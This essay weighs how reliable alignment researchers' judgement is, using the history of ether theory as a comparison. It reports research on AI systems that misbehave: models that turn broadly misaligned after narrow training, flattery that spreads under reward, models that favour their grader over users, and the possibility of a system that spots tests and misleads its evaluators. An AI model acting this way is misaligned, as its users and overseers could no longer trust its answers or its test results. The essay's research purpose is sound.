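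Alignment researchers have a similar problem with "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, starts behaving badly in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis. *Position* (2026) describes a test of two models trained on harmless data, one on aesthetic preferences and the other on scatological ones. Each model answered eight questions 150 times each, and another AI model scored the answers for coherence and alignment. Among the coherent answers, 5.9% from the first model and 4.5% from the second counted as misaligned. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

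The result could mean that harmless training also makes models misaligned, as *Position* interprets it, or that the test counts answers that are merely odd. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* partly supports the second explanation. It also reports apparent misalignment after harmless training, but its researchers read the answers themselves and concluded that the usual method had wrongly counted several types of answer as misaligned. Jan Betley, who led the original work on emergent misalignment, suggests more broadly in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) that the language researchers use to describe AI models is probably holding alignment science back.

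Carlsmith answers the objection by saying that his categories are about how people evaluate research, not the thinking it requires. Once someone suggests that an experiment measured the wrong thing, others can usually test the suggestion. With emergent misalignment, for example, people could check the scoring by reading the answers. But the reader pointed out that nobody can easily check that a study has no conceptual mistakes left to find. Carlsmith's division is still useful for judging which mistakes people can confirm, but it gives less assurance that people will notice them.

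### Alignment researchers and nineteenth-century physicists

The case of the ether is a misleading guide to alignment researchers' judgement, because it makes that judgement look less trustworthy than it is in some respects and more trustworthy in others.

| | Physicists in 1880 | Alignment researchers now | As a guide, the ether is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of community | Small | Small | Neither |
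| Age of theories | The wave theory had decades of tests behind it | Ten years or less for many theories | Too hopeful |
| Rivals | No worked-out alternative | Several proposals | Too gloomy |
| Speed of feedback | Often decades | Often months for current models, but perhaps too late for superintelligence | Too gloomy for current models, too hopeful for superintelligence |
| Incentives | Mainly reputation | Reputation, and often an employer's commercial interests | Too hopeful |
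| AI-written arguments | None | A growing share of the research | Probably too hopeful |

The size of a field matters only in comparison with other past cases. Thousands of geologists from many countries have examined claims such as continental drift, so the record of such claims would be too optimistic a guide to alignment, which has few experts.

Alignment is a young field, so its theories have passed fewer tests than the ether had. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) looks back at one of the field's founding texts, a blog post by the researcher Paul Christiano from November 2016. Christiano argued that people might build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that researchers should prepare for this case. Morgan S says that this became more or less the standard view, even though people forgot the original arguments. If so, newcomers may be accepting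 it on trust, as some converts to Lavoisier's chemistry did. Christiano was also recommending what to study, so even if AI develops as he imagined, that will not show that any alignment method works.

Researchers who can compare several theories are less likely to accept one for lack of an alternative. Christiano and others have proposed at least three ways for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. One of these is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right. But Bowkis and colleagues say that existing proposals, including debate, may fail because none has a good way to combine correlated evidence. If they are right, having several proposals protects researchers less than it seems to, because all of them could fail for the same reason.

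Alignment researchers can get feedback on current models far faster than physicists could on the ether. Carlsmith points out that researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal workings and run experiments at computer speed. By contrast, Fizeau tested Fresnel's formula 33 years after Fresnel proposed it. But physicists could be wrong about the ether for a century without causing a disaster. If an AI could do irreversible harm, researchers need to find their mistakes before it is deployed, and nobody yet knows how quickly they can do that.

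Many alignment researchers work for companies that make money by releasing the models they study. Such a company has a commercial reason to prefer theories that imply its next model is safe. This doesn't make its researchers wrong, and researchers at universities and government institutes have different incentives. Carlsmith notes that companies also have good reason to work out how to evaluate AI-written research, because they need to do this in other fields if they want to automate research there. He warns, though, that the solutions may come too late to help with alignment.

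AI-written research has no close parallel in the history of physics. A competent reader could follow Maxwell's reasoning about the ether and use his figures to correct his arithmetic. AI agents may produce more research than people have time to read, make kinds of mistakes that reviewers don't expect, and eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. They can also help reviewers find mistakes. After Rosu and Wang changed how they rewarded their small auditing model, it matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure of audit quality. Whether AI makes theories easier or harder to judge therefore depends partly on whether it improves faster at checking arguments than at making bad ones look good.

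### Theories that have begun to make predictions

Some alignment theory has recently moved from Carlsmith's conceptual category into normal science. One example is the study of why a trait becomes more common while a model learns from rewards. Researchers have borrowed an equation for this from George Price, who studied evolution. In its simplest form, it is

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness

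In training, reward takes the place of fitness. Suppose half of a model's answers contain flattery and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the other half earn 0.5. The overall average reward is 0.55, and the covariance between flattery and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. If answers become more common in proportion to their reward, the share with flattery rises by 0.025/0.55, or about 4.5 percentage points, in one round. This happens even if flattery didn't cause the higher reward and only occurs more often in answers that are good for other reasons.

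*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the equation closely followed the changes in a simple simulation, and also tests it on small language models. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the equation is close to an accounting identity. If researchers keep measuring the covariance during training, they are describing each step more than forecasting where training will end.

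*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which a theory could easily have failed. The researchers measured how common each behaviour was before this stage of training and how strongly the reward favoured it. They fitted one constant on a single training run, then compared their predictions with the results of 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains in reward was 0.79. Using the same constant and only measurements from before this stage, they also predicted whether various kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

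Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a general framework for these effects in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) and tested it on several training setups. They say that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion, and that measurements would let people compare and test those arguments. One argument the framework addresses is that more varied training favours models that pursue reward itself, because seeking reward works in every environment, while a specialised habit works in only a few. *Physics of RL* had earlier derived this from a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking wins if there is enough variety, even if it starts out very rare.

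Tests of reward-seeking also show that feedback can come quickly. Writers on alignment were discussing reward-seeking by 2022, and in July 2026 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI described a way to measure it. They took versions of one model from different stages of training and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. By 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) had reported the same test on another model, Olmo 3, and found no such effect.

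One failed replication, done during a training course, does not refute the original finding, because the two models were trained differently. Someone could fairly defend the finding by arguing that Olmo's training was not varied enough, if they also specified how much variety is enough and tested it. Otherwise the defence would resemble the adjustments to ether theory that made the ether's motion undetectable without predicting anything new.

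Researchers have also moved from conceptual work to experiments on other questions. Carlsmith's list of conceptual work includes a 2019 paper on how a trained system might end up with goals of its own. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed their behaviour in over 250 unfamiliar environments. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes attempts to predict from training data whether a model will become misaligned, for example by rating how far training on the data would give it a coherent bad character.

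Researchers are building a track record for these theories of a kind that the ether example can't provide, but it covers only current models. It would be weaker evidence about a system that could recognise a test and deliberately mislead the people running it.

### Testing the researchers directly

If people can measure alignment researchers' judgement, they don't need to infer it from that of nineteenth-century physicists. Four kinds of evidence would help, and early versions of some exist.

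Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues ran a small survey asking people to predict the result. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the respondents did not expect it, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. This is evidence of poor foresight, but the case is selected for its outcome, because emergent misalignment became well known partly for being surprising. A survey about one surprising result cannot show how often researchers predict results correctly. A fairer test would collect forecasts for every experiment a laboratory starts in a given year.

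Asking for probabilities would also reveal overconfidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a researcher gives ten predictions a 90% chance each, and seven come true:

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25

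This researcher is right 70% of the time, which is better than guessing, but is so overconfident that they score no better than someone who knows nothing. They would have scored 0.21 if they had said 70% each time.

Opinion surveys are less useful unless they ask about something people can check later. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists in AI reliability and security to rate research areas out of five for importance and for tractability, then multiplied the two averages. The highest-ranked areas were mostly practical evaluation and monitoring, not theory. Overseeing AI agents scored 19.7 out of 25, based on nine ratings, and tests of hacking ability scored 19.1, based on four. The survey dates these judgements, but nobody can say whether they were right without first deciding what would count as success in each area.

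Regular polls would also record which theories the field accepts. *Community polls on alignment controversies* polled a panel of 15 alignment researchers and the public, and says that people have very different impressions of where the community stands. Without such records, a future historian would have to guess how widely a theory was accepted, as historians do for the ether.

Researchers could read the question and method of a completed study, without seeing its results, and judge which theory the results would support. Carlsmith suggests a version for testing methods of supervision, in which physicists who know little string theory would use an AI to try to reproduce recent results that the AI has not seen. Using alignment theory instead of string theory would bring the test closer to the judgements that alignment researchers have to make.

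*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tests AI models by having them complete safety papers with parts removed. A model may have memorized the paper, so a participant in the discussion checked for this by giving the model only the title and authors and asking for as many details as it could reproduce. Human experts have often read the important papers in their field too, so a test of people would have to use unpublished work. A study that asked people and models the same questions could show whose judgement to trust when they disagree.

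*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, to see whether they notice. If they missed simple flaws, they couldn't be expected to catch subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks the idea mostly doesn't work in its current form. The author says the most similar attempt was a study by Marks and colleagues in which several teams examined a model that had been tampered with. That study tested how well people find faults in a model, which is a different skill from finding faults in a theory.

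Carlsmith suggests a closer test, which is to plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps. The test also needs sound arguments, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted mistake. Rosu and Wang found that they had to include models without planted faults to keep their auditor's false alarms low. Even a good result would leave some doubt, since the mistakes people think of planting may be easier to spot than the ones they make without noticing.

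Nobody seems to have compiled a list of past alignment theories by a fixed rule. Morgan S chose Christiano's post because it is a classic, and Carlsmith chose his examples to illustrate a category, so neither selection can show how often alignment theories fail. A better rule might be to take every proposal or prediction in the papers that one alignment workshop accepted between 2016 and 2020. People who had not worked on those proposals or predictions could record which ones later experiments supported or contradicted, which researchers dropped for other reasons, and which nobody has tested. The untested group might well be the largest, in which case the list would not yield an error rate but would show how much of the field's theory still depends on judgement alone.
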